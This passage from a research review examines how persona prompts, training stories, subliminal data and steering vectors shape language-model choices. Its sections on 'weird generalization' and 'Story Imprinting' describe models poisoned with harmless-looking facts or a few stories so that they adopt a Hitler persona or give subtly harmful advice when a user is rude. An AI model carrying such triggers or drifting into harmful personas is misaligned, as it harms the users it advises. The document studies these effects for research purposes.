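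GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 were also tested with two irrelevant traits, punctuality and attention to detail. On seven-point questions about style, sound and communication, a risk-seeking persona pushed answers out of the middle of the scale 99% of the time, compared with 12% for the irrelevant traits. So the effect on style came mostly from the risk description, not from being assigned a trait of any kind. Punctuality would be a worse control in a cooperation game, because a punctual person may also seem considerate.

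### A phone case and a sales region

The main experiment by Ren and colleagues tests the effect of telling the model in the prompt that an unrelated preference should stay fixed. The persona prefers either variable or stable outcomes, and the model makes two choices for that person. One is which of two sales regions to take on, where both have the same expected sales but one varies more. The other is between two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter.

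Reversing the risk preference should change the region. Whether it should change the phone case depends on what the prompt says about colour, and there are three conditions:

- **Unstated.** The prompt gives only the risk preference, so the model may guess that a risk-taker likes bright colours.
- **Stated preference.** The prompt adds, for example, that the user "strongly prefers muted, understated finishes".
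- **Stated neutrality.** The prompt adds that the user "has no consistent leaning in colour saturation".

The researchers measured how far the colour choice moved with total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(option, risk-seeking) − P(option, cautious)|

If the risk-seeking persona picks tangerine 70% of the time and the cautious one 40%, the distance is ½ × (|.70 − .40| + |.30 − .60|), or .30. A model that picks tangerine 80% of the time for both personas has a distance of 0, so neutrality doesn't require an even split. Ren and colleagues counted any distance above .15 as a shift.

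They tested five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on 477 held-out "worlds", each combining a question with its own hidden settings. Half of the design concerned risk and colour, and the other half patience and a taste for audible feedback. Between 0% and 3.6% of worlds shifted when a preference was stated, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% when neutrality was stated.

The worlds reuse only 40 question texts, and the researchers had also used nearly all of them to choose the prompt wording. They therefore added 200 new items, 160 to test unrelated choices and 40 to test the intended effect. One of the five models was different in this part.

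| Model | Unstated | Stated neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 51% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 76% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 79% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 67% |

The table gives the share of unrelated items that shifted. Declaring neutrality reduced this share somewhat in three models and not at all in the other two. With a stated preference, at most 1 of 320 comparisons per model shifted. In worlds where the unstated and neutral conditions both produced a large shift, the shifts went in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases, so declaring neutrality had left the original association in place.

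Unrelated choices look stable under a stated preference partly because their probabilities have little room to rise. Raising the log odds of a choice by 1 takes its probability from .50 to .73, but if the model already chooses pewter with probability .990, the same increase takes it only to .996. In log odds, reversing the target trait still moved unrelated choices by 0.34 to 2.87 on average when the prompt stated a strong preference, compared with 2.96 to 10.66 when it stated neutrality. The stated preference therefore greatly reduced the trait's influence, but probabilities hide part of what remained. Stating a preference could also weaken the intended effect, which fell to 82% of its original size in Qwen3-32B when the preference was for the muted or quiet option.

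The model may be using the only description it has because it must choose something and has no colour preference to go on, as the instruction view would predict. Ren and colleagues therefore added an "indifferent" option. Either the shifts stayed high or, in OLMo-2-32B, the intended effect dropped to between 13% and 29% of its size. Paraphrasing the neutrality statement, forbidding the model to draw the inference and adding a long life story did not reliably work either.

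The association doesn't depend on the phrase "risk-seeking". The researchers invented a trait, "DAX-7", and defined it only through examples of people choosing variable outcomes. It shifted style choices about as much as the ordinary label did (9.13 and 9.06 in log odds). Limiting the definition of DAX-7 to uncertain outcomes reduced the shift in style choices to 1.32, but also roughly halved the intended effect. In six pairs of larger models, the shifts before instruction tuning accounted for 62% to 81% of the variation in the shifts after it. The link between risk and bright colours therefore seems to come largely from the models' initial training text, which is more consistent with a stereotype than with the models following an instruction.

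### How a colour can change a measured risk effect

Drift in an unrelated choice matters more if it contaminates the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Ren and colleagues tested this with 60 choices between two investment funds, one more volatile than the other. The prompt said the person had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. The risk effect was the difference in how often the two personas chose the more volatile fund.

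Averaged over five models, this effect was 95.0 percentage points when the volatile fund had the vivid brochure and 69.5 when the colours were swapped, a gap of 25.5 points. Without colours, it was 97.7. Using each colour arrangement half the time would give about 82, which does not recover the effect measured without colours.

| Model | Worlds that shifted under neutrality | Gap in the risk effect (points) | Correct reports of neutrality |
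|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 60.4% | 53.6 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.0% | 49.9 | 97.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 76.3% | 25.6 | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.7% | 1.6 | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 59.7% | −3.2 | 64.6% |

The average of 25.5 combines three models with large gaps and two with almost none. Mistral shifted in most of the colour and sound worlds, but the brochures barely affected its investments, so drift in one choice does not necessarily bias another.

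A manipulation check would not have revealed the problem. Qwen3-32B correctly reported the colour neutrality 97.5% of the time, but the brochure colours still changed its risk effect by 50 points. Mistral gave the least accurate reports but had one of the smallest gaps.

### Blocking the model's access to the risk description

Ren and colleagues then blocked attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text while processing later text, in two places, one at a time. Stopping the models from drawing on the risk description while they processed the neutrality statement did not reliably reduce the colour shifts and often increased them. Stopping them from drawing on the description while they compared the two phone cases cut the shifts by 72.1% to 87.8%, and the models still reported neutrality correctly at least 97.7% of the time.

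The model also needs the second route to choose a sales region. When the researchers blocked it in the 20% of attention heads that contributed most, the average distance on unrelated choices fell from .328 to .096, but only 52% of the intended effect remained. When they blocked the route completely, 3% remained. No setting removed the drift and kept the intended effect in all five models, though this result covers only the interventions they tried, all on open models. The researchers also found that a risk-seeking persona changed style choices in eight models from commercial and other developers, but they did not test those models on stated neutrality in the same way.

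### What the model fills in when the prompt is silent

Most persona experiments leave colour, age and income unspecified. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that leaving such details out biases simulated experiments, even though it is good practice with people. Human subjects already have an age, an income and a history that the treatment can't change, and random assignment balances these between conditions. With a simulated person, the model infers any missing details from the whole prompt, including the treatment, so changing the treatment can also change the person.

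In their example, they asked GPT-4o mini about 40 grocery products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the normal price, without revealing that the price was experimental. At higher prices, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. In a survey of 991 people, demand fell as the price rose. The model's simulated demand first rose and then fell, perhaps because a high price implied an expensive shop or a better product.

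Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. "The product costs $6" can mean that an experimenter set the price to $6 or that a shopper happened to find it at $6. In the notation of causal inference, these are different quantities:

P(purchase | do(price = 6)) and P(purchase | price = 6)

The price carries information about the shop in the second but not in the first. If both questions produce the same prompt but have different right answers, no model can answer both correctly.

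The same argument applies to a persona. "You are warm" may lead the model to fill in an older age, or a job such as nurse rather than trader, and some of the extra cooperation may come from that age or job. The parallel isn't exact, because a price is external to the shopper while warmth is part of the person, so some of what the model fills in may normally go with warmth.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, propose detecting such changes with negative control outcomes, which are facts about the simulated person that the treatment could not have altered. In one experiment, an assistant either praised or criticised a film. The researchers then asked the simulated user about traits such as race, citizenship and political party, each in a separate branch of the conversation so that the answers could not influence one another. The distributions of answers differed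 between conditions in many models, although the two smallest and oldest showed little difference in the film experiment.

Lin and colleagues also use total variation distance, but they estimate it from sampled answers, which makes the estimate too high on average. Two sets of 30 answers drawn from the same 50–50 distribution will differ by about .10 by chance, and two sets of 5 by about .25. An experimenter should compare the observed distance with that chance level rather than with zero. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the answer probabilities directly from the open models.

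### Hiding the design or specifying the person

Gui and Toubia tried to remedy this by specifying everything that should stay fixed, and found that each added detail can become too important. After they stated the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a far more rigid rule than real shoppers follow. As they expanded a description from 14 characteristics to 30, the prediction error fell and then rose.

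Which details an experimenter adds seems to matter more than how many. In the survey experiment by Lin and colleagues, adding region, income, education and marital status made several models drift more between conditions, but later additions related to the survey's topic reduced the drift. Bhattacharyya and Singla likewise found that personas with the same number of attributes differed in how well they matched people, and that a persona that worked in one domain often failed in another. The results on stated neutrality add another difficulty, since a model may not act on a detail in the prompt.

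Gui and Toubia prefer to reveal the design. In their unblinded prompt, they tell the model that the price is random and give its range. This prompt reduced prediction error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. In GPT-4o mini, the error fell from .532 to .397. But the prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so the new role may account for some of the improvement.

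Revealing the design suits Gui and Toubia, who want to predict what people will buy. It is a problem in a persona experiment meant to measure how a model will act, because the model is then asked for a forecast instead of a choice. It can also cause demand effects, like the conformity gpt-oss-120B showed once the prompt named the Asch experiment.

| Design | Demand effects | Unstated features of the person |
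|---|---|---|
| Hidden, with a short persona | Least likely | Free to vary with the trait |
| Hidden, with a long specification | More likely, since the list may look like a study | Mostly fixed, but the listed details may get too much weight |
| Revealed | Most likely | Less likely to vary, if the model uses the information |

No design in the table avoids both problems. A reasonable compromise is to hide the design and specify only the few features that could plausibly affect the choice. Lin and colleagues suggest drawing the values of these features from a mixture of what the model imagines in the two conditions. For example, if the model imagines a woman in 80% of runs with the warm persona and 50% with the neutral one, the experimenter would specify a woman in 65% of runs in both. Asking about other features in separate conversations would then show how much drift remains. This procedure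 reduced drift in many of their tests but not all, and GPT-OSS-20B changed little.

### Which spread is legitimate

Traits are linked in people too. Ren and colleagues cite human research that links sensation seeking with musical taste, and real risk-takers may also like brighter phone cases. If so, a model that shifts its colour choice when the prompt doesn't mention colour could be simulating people correctly. The researchers did not compare their models with people, because they judged each choice against what the prompt said. Their unstated condition therefore shows that the persona affects choices the prompt doesn't mention, but not that it affects them more than it should.

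If the prompt instead says that someone has no colour preference, a risk-taker and a cautious person who both fit that description should choose colours in roughly the same way. A large shift then contradicts the prompt, even if risk-taking and colour preference are correlated in the general population.

Human correlations provide an estimate of how much a feature should change when the prompt doesn't mention it. If two traits correlate r in people, someone d standard deviations higher on the first should be about r × d standard deviations higher on the second. Suppose agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate .30, and a persona raises agreeableness by 2 standard deviations. Conscientiousness should then rise by about 0.6 standard deviations, and a rise of 2 would exaggerate the human correlation. If the prompt also fixed conscientiousness at the average, the expected rise would be 0.

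Okada and colleagues used this kind of reference for their personas, drawing the five trait scores so that they correlate as they do in people. Those correlations show how traits go together, but not how agreeable people choose phone cases or answer questions about refund rules. To find that out, an experimenter would need people to complete a personality questionnaire and then answer the same unrelated questions as the model.

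The comparison should use the difference between the model's shift and the human shift, because a ratio is misleading when the human shift is close to zero. If people shift by 0.5 percentage points and the model by 5, the model's shift is ten times as large but only 4.5 points bigger. Estimating the human shift to within 5 points takes about 770 people in each of two groups when the choice is close to evenly split. The experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a difference between the model and people to accept.

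An agent doing a job should be judged against what its developer wants rather than how people behave, so a warm refund agent should state the policy accurately even if agreeable people would soften it.

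## Whether a trait can be induced without describing it

The tests so far keep a description of the trait in the prompt and change the wording, the task or the baseline around it. Indirect induction leaves the description out. The model gets examples, stories or training data from which it could pick up warmth, but no text calls anyone warm or cooperative. If the model then shares credit more generously, it can't be following a persona sentence.

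Indirect induction is therefore the strongest control against the instruction view. It is a weaker control against the stereotype view, because a model that infers from a story that its character is kind may still imitate the kind characters of popular fiction. Demand effects are less likely when the trait comes from training, because the experimenter can give the trained model and the comparison model the same prompt.

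The methods differ in how much they still give away.

| Method | Example for warmth | What the text may still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Life story in the prompt | A woman's account of her childhood, work and friendships | The trait, if the narrator comments on her own character |
| Past choices in the prompt | A list of loans, favours and forgiven debts | The expected act, if the task resembles the list |
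| Fine-tuning on stories | Thousands of short scenes with a warm character | The expected act, if a scene depicts it |
| Fine-tuning on data with no visible link | Lists of numbers written by a warm model | Nothing that a reader could point to |

### Life stories

In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic (April 2026) tested whether a life story can convey a personality. They started with 290 people's scores on the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire that measures traits similar to the Big Five plus a sixth, honesty-humility. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores into a character description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that character in a 24-part life-story interview, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in the questionnaire after reading only the interview. The resulting scores correlated .750 with the people's own, about 85% of the correlation found when people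 retake such a questionnaire.

A life story can therefore convey a lot about personality. A persona experiment must also give the story to a fresh model and see what it chooses, which Wigler and colleagues did not do. GPT-4.1 had also received a description of every trait, so it could have repeated that wording in the stories. The researchers searched the stories for near-copies of questionnaire items and found none, but they counted only sentences with a Jaccard index above .7. A sentence saying that Alex "rarely stays in the background during social occasions" scores about .43 against the questionnaire item it copies, so this search would have missed it. On average, each story also contained 7.9 self-descriptions that overlapped with the items in theme.

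Wigler and colleagues also compared the stories with real conversations from 248 of the same people. Nine of ten features, such as vulnerability and warmth, were significantly correlated between the two, with coefficients from .131 to .268. Some of this correlation may be due to the character descriptions, which included biographical facts from those conversations.

Other researchers build life stories differently. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite all 65 survey answers as a biography, so the biography restates the survey. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) had a model answer a series of interview questions, with its earlier answers included each time. The second method suits indirect induction better, because an experimenter can run it without a trait profile and ask raters afterwards how warm each narrator seems.

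### Facts and past choices

*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports that models act on personas consistent with the behaviour shown in their context. A list of someone's kind acts might therefore make a model kinder. But if the list shows a player cooperating in earlier prisoner's dilemmas, and the task is another one, the model can cooperate just by continuing the pattern, so the listed acts should come from a different part of life than the task.

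*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes fine-tuning a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him by itself, but the model adopted a Hitler persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, got a similar result without any training by putting such facts in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. With more facts, its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53.

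None of these facts is an instruction to be cruel. The model seems to have inferred who the person was and filled in the rest from what it had learned about him. This kind of inference is consistent with both the trait view and the stereotype view. Harmless facts about an ordinary warm person may have a much weaker effect, because there is no famous biography for the model to recognise.

### Stories about other people

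*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) fine-tuned models on short stories about people and then tested them in ordinary chats unrelated to stories. Each training example was a request for a story followed by the story, and the requests did not mention the trait.

In the first experiment, a character gives good advice until someone insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 100 (1.7%) included the insult and the harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of chats with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The test scenarios, which included home safety and personal finance, did not appear in the stories.

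A model can therefore pick up a behaviour from very few examples. But the stories depict the act that the test measures, and only the test's topics are new.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Its characters help colleagues with spreadsheets or comfort people in distress, and always do it well. Only the narration hints at how they feel. One character's fingertips rest on the spreadsheet like a pianist's on familiar keys, while another's fingers pause mid-keystroke. The researchers discarded any story in which either of two judge models found an openly stated preference. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind and asked it to choose between pairs of tasks.

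| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Character likes spreadsheets, dislikes giving support | 66% | 61% |
| Character dislikes spreadsheets, likes giving support | 16% | 32% |

The second pair of tasks did not appear in training, but the two sets of stories still produced a gap of 29 percentage points on it, compared with 50 on the first pair, so more than half of the effect carried over. Nearly all of the 29-point gap came from the stories about characters who like spreadsheets, since the opposite stories moved the second choice only 4 points from neutral.

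This is some of the best evidence that a model can acquire a fairly general preference from text that never states it. But the outcome is closer to a self-report than to a behavioural task, because it measures only the model's stated preference between tasks. A stereotype that analytical people enjoy both spreadsheets and puzzles would also explain the result.

A model adopts more of a character's habits when the character resembles it more closely. In another experiment, researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, one type of character began talking about bees and the other about crows, and the researchers swapped the animals in half of the runs. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test replies and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%.

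The resemblance can involve features an experimenter would not think of. GPT-4.1 adopted a character's habit 49.6% of the time when the character had a mug or sweatshirt from an elite university, and 21.7% of the time when the university was less prestigious. The researchers inserted the university names last, so the two groups of characters were otherwise alike.

An assistant usually resembles a warm character more than a cold one, so cold stories may have less effect simply because the model learns less from them. To check for this, the experimenter could give both characters the same harmless quirk, such as mentioning otters, and measure how often the model picks it up from each set of stories. If the quirk transfers twice as often from the warm stories, the two trait effects are not directly comparable.

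Training on stories can change a model's choices even when the stories favor neither side, so the comparison model should be trained on neutral stories. In one test, GPT-4.1 chose between a charity for future generations and one for people alive today. It chose the future-focused charity 16.3% of the time before training and 69.2% of the time after training on stories that argued equally for both sides. When the stories also linked the future-focused characters with elite universities, the rate was 71.8%. The university link therefore added 2.6 percentage points, but it would appear to add 55.5 if the baseline were the untrained model.

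### Data with no visible link to the trait

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, further trained Llama-3-8B on eleven collections of existing text, including legal opinions, classic literature and biomedical papers. This is continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict more text. They then gave each version a Big Five questionnaire of about 1,000 items.

No trait score moved by more than 0.42 on the five-point scale. All eleven collections lowered extraversion, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16, and ten of them lowered neuroticism, so much of the change probably comes from further training of any kind. The differences between collections are better evidence of the effect of content, and for extraversion they were at most 0.25. Agreeableness stayed between 2.86 and 3.14, close to its original 3.07.

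Wang and colleagues conclude that features of the training text, such as how often it gives commands, cause the personality differences. The study can't establish this because its eleven text collections differ in many ways at once. It is also weak evidence that training on ordinary text gives a model traits that affect its choices. It measured only questionnaire answers and knowledge tests, and it used Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning, a condition that earlier work linked to inconsistent questionnaire answers.

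A preference can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. For example, if a "teacher" model is told it loves owls and then writes lists of numbers, a "student" model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls, although no list mentions them.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, studied how such traits get through. They used two small models, 16 traits (eight animals and eight emotions) and six formats without words, such as numbers and punctuation. They banned the character that each teacher overused and looked at what the teacher wrote next. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, the teacher began to overuse another character, as a squeezed balloon bulges somewhere else, hence the title. When they banned all digits, the snail teacher wrote "Snail", and when they banned "Snail", it wrote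 misspellings of the name.

Removing visible cues from training data therefore doesn't necessarily remove the trait. This is useful for inducing a trait indirectly, but number lists can still reflect the trait. Across 28 animals, teachers told to love large or fast ones tended to write more numbers of 700 and above. Students don't seem to rely on this pattern, because transfer was about the same after the researchers equalised the average first digit of two teachers' lists.

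The choice of teacher had a real but tiny effect on students. In the main comparison, between ravens and snails, it changed a student's log odds of preferring one name to the other by .017, or less than 2% in the odds. Kim and Choi measured only preferences between names, so their experiment does not show that a broad trait such as warmth can pass from teacher to student through numbers.

### How a cue can return

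A training story may depict the tested act, and spot checks can easily miss it. If a share p of the stories depicts the act, the chance that a random sample of n stories contains none of them is:

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

In the harmful-advice experiment, 1.7% of the stories contained harmful advice. Someone who read 50 stories would have had a 43% chance of seeing none, and would have needed to read about 180 to reduce that chance to 5%. It is safer to have a model screen every story for the behavior, remove the ones it flags and train again. If the effect remains, it doesn't depend on the removed stories.

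The narrator of a generated biography may state the trait outright. To test whether this matters, the experimenter can replace every sentence of self-description with a neutral one of the same length. This would remove "I have always been a giving person" but could leave "I lent my brother the deposit for his flat", as long as the task doesn't involve lending. If the effect disappears, the model was probably relying on the self-descriptions.

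A trained habit may also be much narrower than the trait it seems to express. Kim and Choi fine-tuned some teachers on answers such as "My favorite animal is the raven", and these teachers preferred their own animal in all 40 test pairs. But training had mostly made the first fragment of the animal's name more likely everywhere. In the four teachers they examined, the fragment became about 15 times as likely after "The capital of France is" and about 8,000 times as likely where the sentence called for a feared animal. Training teachers to dislike an animal raised the probability of its name about as much as training them to like it.

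Questions with the opposite meaning can detect whether a model is responding to wording rather than expressing a trait. A model that loves ravens should not readily name them as its greatest fear. A model trained to be warm should become less willing to help with a cruel prank, even though the request contains the word "help".

The experimenter should also test the trait in another kind of task. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, compared 54 models that had no added persona. Models' survey answers about risk predicted the riskiness of their advice on people's real dilemmas, but their choices between lotteries did not. A model trained to prefer gambles in lotteries may therefore give the same career advice as before.

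*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites earlier findings that describing a trait in the prompt during training can make the trait appear less in other contexts. For example, if an experimenter adds "You are a warm assistant" to every training example, the model may be warm mainly when that sentence is present.

### Whether a trained trait and a prompted one are the same

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of 30 tests for comparing ways to induce a persona. It gives two main scores from 0 to 1. Identity depth measures how firmly the model speaks as the character, including when a user asks it to stop. Value drift measures how far its answers move towards harm. These are the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

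| How the researchers induced the persona | Identity depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical facts in the prompt | .48 | .09 |
| Fine-tuning, with the persona tied to a tag in the prompt | .59 | .09 |
| Fine-tuning without a tag | .72 | .41 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | .85 | .18 |
| A prompt that also asks for answers in character | .99 | .64 |

Prompting with the bare name produced a deeper identity than fine-tuning but less than half the value drift. This suggests that prompting and training differ in more than strength, because if strength were the only difference, the method with the deeper identity should also have more value drift. Adding the request to answer in character more than tripled the drift, which suggests that much of the full prompt's effect comes from that instruction.

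These scores come from one character on one model, with GPT-4.1 also serving as the judge. The drift score counts only harmful changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the full prompt much more, with an identity depth of .35. A reader of the post also doubted that prompting can match training, because an earlier study found a large difference between them on adversarial questions.

The type of training also matters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model claimed the right identity 98.4% of the time, but when a user challenged a false belief from the character's era, it defended the belief only 14.2% of the time. A longer method, which trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview and then on self-descriptions in character, raised the second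 figure to 62.3%. Both versions also had a persona prompt during the tests, so the difference comes from the training.

*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares telling Qwen-2.5 to "act paranoid" with fine-tuning it on paranoid behaviour. The prompted model added reminders that it was an AI, while the fine-tuned model gave paranoid answers without them. The researchers interpret this as a change in the model's basic tendencies. But the fine-tuned model may also have learned to leave out the reminders, so their absence is weak evidence of a deeper trait.

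Training can produce a less trait-like result than prompting. Kim and Choi compared the patterns of symbols that teachers produced under their bans, leaving out fragments of the trait's name. In Qwen3-4B, two wordings of the same persona prompt gave patterns that agreed at 44% to 93% of the highest level possible given random variation. Two fine-tuning runs on the same trait mostly agreed at less than 20%. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because a new training run may be a bigger change than a new wording. Still, the prompted teachers responded to what the animal was like, while the fine-tuned ones had mainly learned part of its name.

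Successfully inducing a trait through stories, or through a vector built from the model's own choices, shows that a model can have a disposition without reading a description of it. This does not validate persona prompts in general, because the same model might still treat "You are warm and cooperative" as an order to pick the move called "cooperate".

The crow experiment is better evidence about persona prompts. After training on both sets of stories, Kimi-K2.6 normally favoured the helpful characters' habit. When the researchers used a system prompt to make it dismissive, it switched to the dismissive characters' habit. The switch is hard to explain on the instruction view, because a request to be dismissive isn't an instruction to talk about crows. The prompt seems to have evoked a type of character, along with whatever the model had learned about that type. The result also shows that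 a persona prompt can bring in behaviour unrelated to the requested trait.

To test whether a particular persona prompt has the same effect as training, an experimenter could train one copy of a model on stories about warm people and give another copy the prompt. Both would do the same 20 tasks, with neutral stories and a neutral prompt as their baselines. If the two copies changed most on the same tasks, the prompt and the training probably produce a similar disposition. If the prompted copy changed only where an option matched the prompt's wording, then even if the stories made the other copy warmer, that would be little evidence that the prompt does the same.

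## What steering the model's internal activations shows

An experimenter can also push a model towards a trait without a persona prompt, by changing the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word or part of a word as the model processes text. Some directions in the space of these lists correspond to recognisable features, such as how polite the text is. A steering vector is a direction that the experimenter adds to the activations to push the output towards a trait.

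To build a vector for warmth, the experimenter runs the model on texts that express warmth and on matching texts that express coldness, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts:

v = average activations for warm texts − average activations for cold texts

During the test, the experimenter adds the vector to the activations at one or more layers:

steered activations = activations + α × v

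Here α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards coldness.

The prompt now contains only the game, with no persona sentence to follow and fewer cues that this is a personality study. But the wording of the original texts can still matter, because v contains everything that consistently differed between the two sets. If every warm text included "cooperative", v will carry the model's associations with that word, and adding it may make a move called "cooperate" more likely. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that differences in length, syntax and answer format can also end up in the vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector built from a model's right and wrong answers picks up a preference for one answer label when most of the wrong answers concern the same label.

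### Steered traits in cooperation games

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, researchers built vectors for the Big Five traits from contrasting prompts. They added these vectors to the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo as it played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The agreeableness vector raised the model's median cooperation rate from 0 to .44 against an opponent that always defects, and raised its forgiveness rate from 0 to .75 when an opponent returned to cooperating.

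In another version of the game, the model announced a move before making one. Without steering, its move differed from its announcement in a median of 70% of rounds. With the agreeableness vector, this fell to 0% against an altruistic opponent and 10% against a selfish one. The researchers interpret this as greater honesty, but the only permitted announcements were "cooperate" and "defect", so a vector that made the word "cooperate" more likely everywhere would have the same effect. The researchers compared steered models with an unsteered one but not with one steered in a random direction. The vectors for conscientiousness and openness also cut unprovoked defection to zero, so that result wasn't specific to agreeableness.

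Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector from answers to 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping colleagues. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B in the dictator game, where one player divides $100 with another who has no say. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. They also tested a forgiveness vector in a trust game against a partner who had betrayed the model. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence, and another model rated its answers as more forgiving. But the steered model's choices became less forgiving, so relying on the ratings alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

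Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". They built a vector from the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B that distinguished the two prompts both in the dictator game and in eight variations. Steering with this vector changed the model's choices in other games. As an investor in a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness.

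This is good evidence that the effect can carry over to new games, and differences in length or style between the prompts can't explain it. But steering towards generosity always meant naming a larger number. In the ultimatum game, it raised the smallest offer the model would accept, although one might expect a generous player to accept less. The researchers used three short maths puzzles to check whether steering changed numerical answers in general, and the answers barely changed. But each puzzle has one right answer, so the model had less freedom to vary its answer than when dividing money.

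### Nine vectors for taking risks

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues directly tested whether wording cues explain steering effects (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, 2026). Their October study used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families.

Each model played the Columbia Card Task and a balloon game in which every pump earns money but may burst the balloon. It had to choose in advance how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump. The researchers measured the log odds that it would choose a number above half the maximum.

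The models also answered two questionnaires, the BFI-44 and DOSPERT. On the BFI-44, high openness and extraversion counted as risk-taking, as did low scores on the other three traits, following the pattern in people. On DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping.

The researchers built vectors in nine ways, using four sources. Since adding any vector might change a model's answers, they also tested eight random directions in each model. They measured a vector's effect as the difference between the model's answers when the vector was added and when it was subtracted, divided by the standard deviation of that difference for the random directions. A vector "cleared the control" if its effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction.

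| Source of the vectors | Example of the risk-seeking side | Cleared the control in the games | Median effect in the games | Median effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices (2) | No text, only rounds in which it would turn many cards | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
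| Risk dispositions (3) | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles (2) | "extremely outgoing, energetic, sociable" | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors from risk dispositions and Big Five profiles describe a kind of person, as a persona prompt does. Their effects exceeded the control in 31 of 40 combinations of vector, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations of vector, model and game. These vectors made the models describe themselves as bolder without reliably making them take more risks. Researchers found a similar gap between self-report and behaviour with persona prompts. Further tests applied most of the vectors at up to eight times the original strength, but their average effect on the games stayed within the range of the random directions.

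The median effects of 0.7 (95% interval 0.3 to 1.1) and 0.4 (0.3 to 0.8) were above zero but too small to distinguish from the effect of a single random push. Some of the effect on self-reports may also come from shared wording. For example, one Big Five text says "outgoing, energetic, sociable", and a BFI-44 item reads "is outgoing, sociable".

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the same texts as ordinary prompts. Descriptions of a person again changed self-reports more than choices in the games. The games accounted for a median of 15% of the descriptions' combined effect on games and self-reports, compared with 51% for task instructions.

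But prompts had much larger effects than vectors. Even at the highest strength, the thrill-seeking vector had only about 7% of the matching prompt's effect on the games and 21% of its effect on self-reports. The researchers suggest this may be because a prompt acts partly as an instruction. Since the vector doesn't reproduce most of the prompt's effect, its null result doesn't show that the prompt has no effect on choices.

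### Removing surface directions

Only the task-instruction vectors changed both game behavior and self-reports, so they looked most like a general disposition. To find out how much of their effect came from surface cues, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more vectors. Seven came from contrasts about quantities or game vocabulary that never mentioned risk. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with "few cards", and another contrasted large and small numbers in answers to everyday questions, such as how many copies to print. The other five concerned the questionnaires, capturing the format of a rating scale and agreement with particular statements, some about taking risks.

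The researchers then removed these directions from each steering vector by projection:

v′ = v − Σ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ

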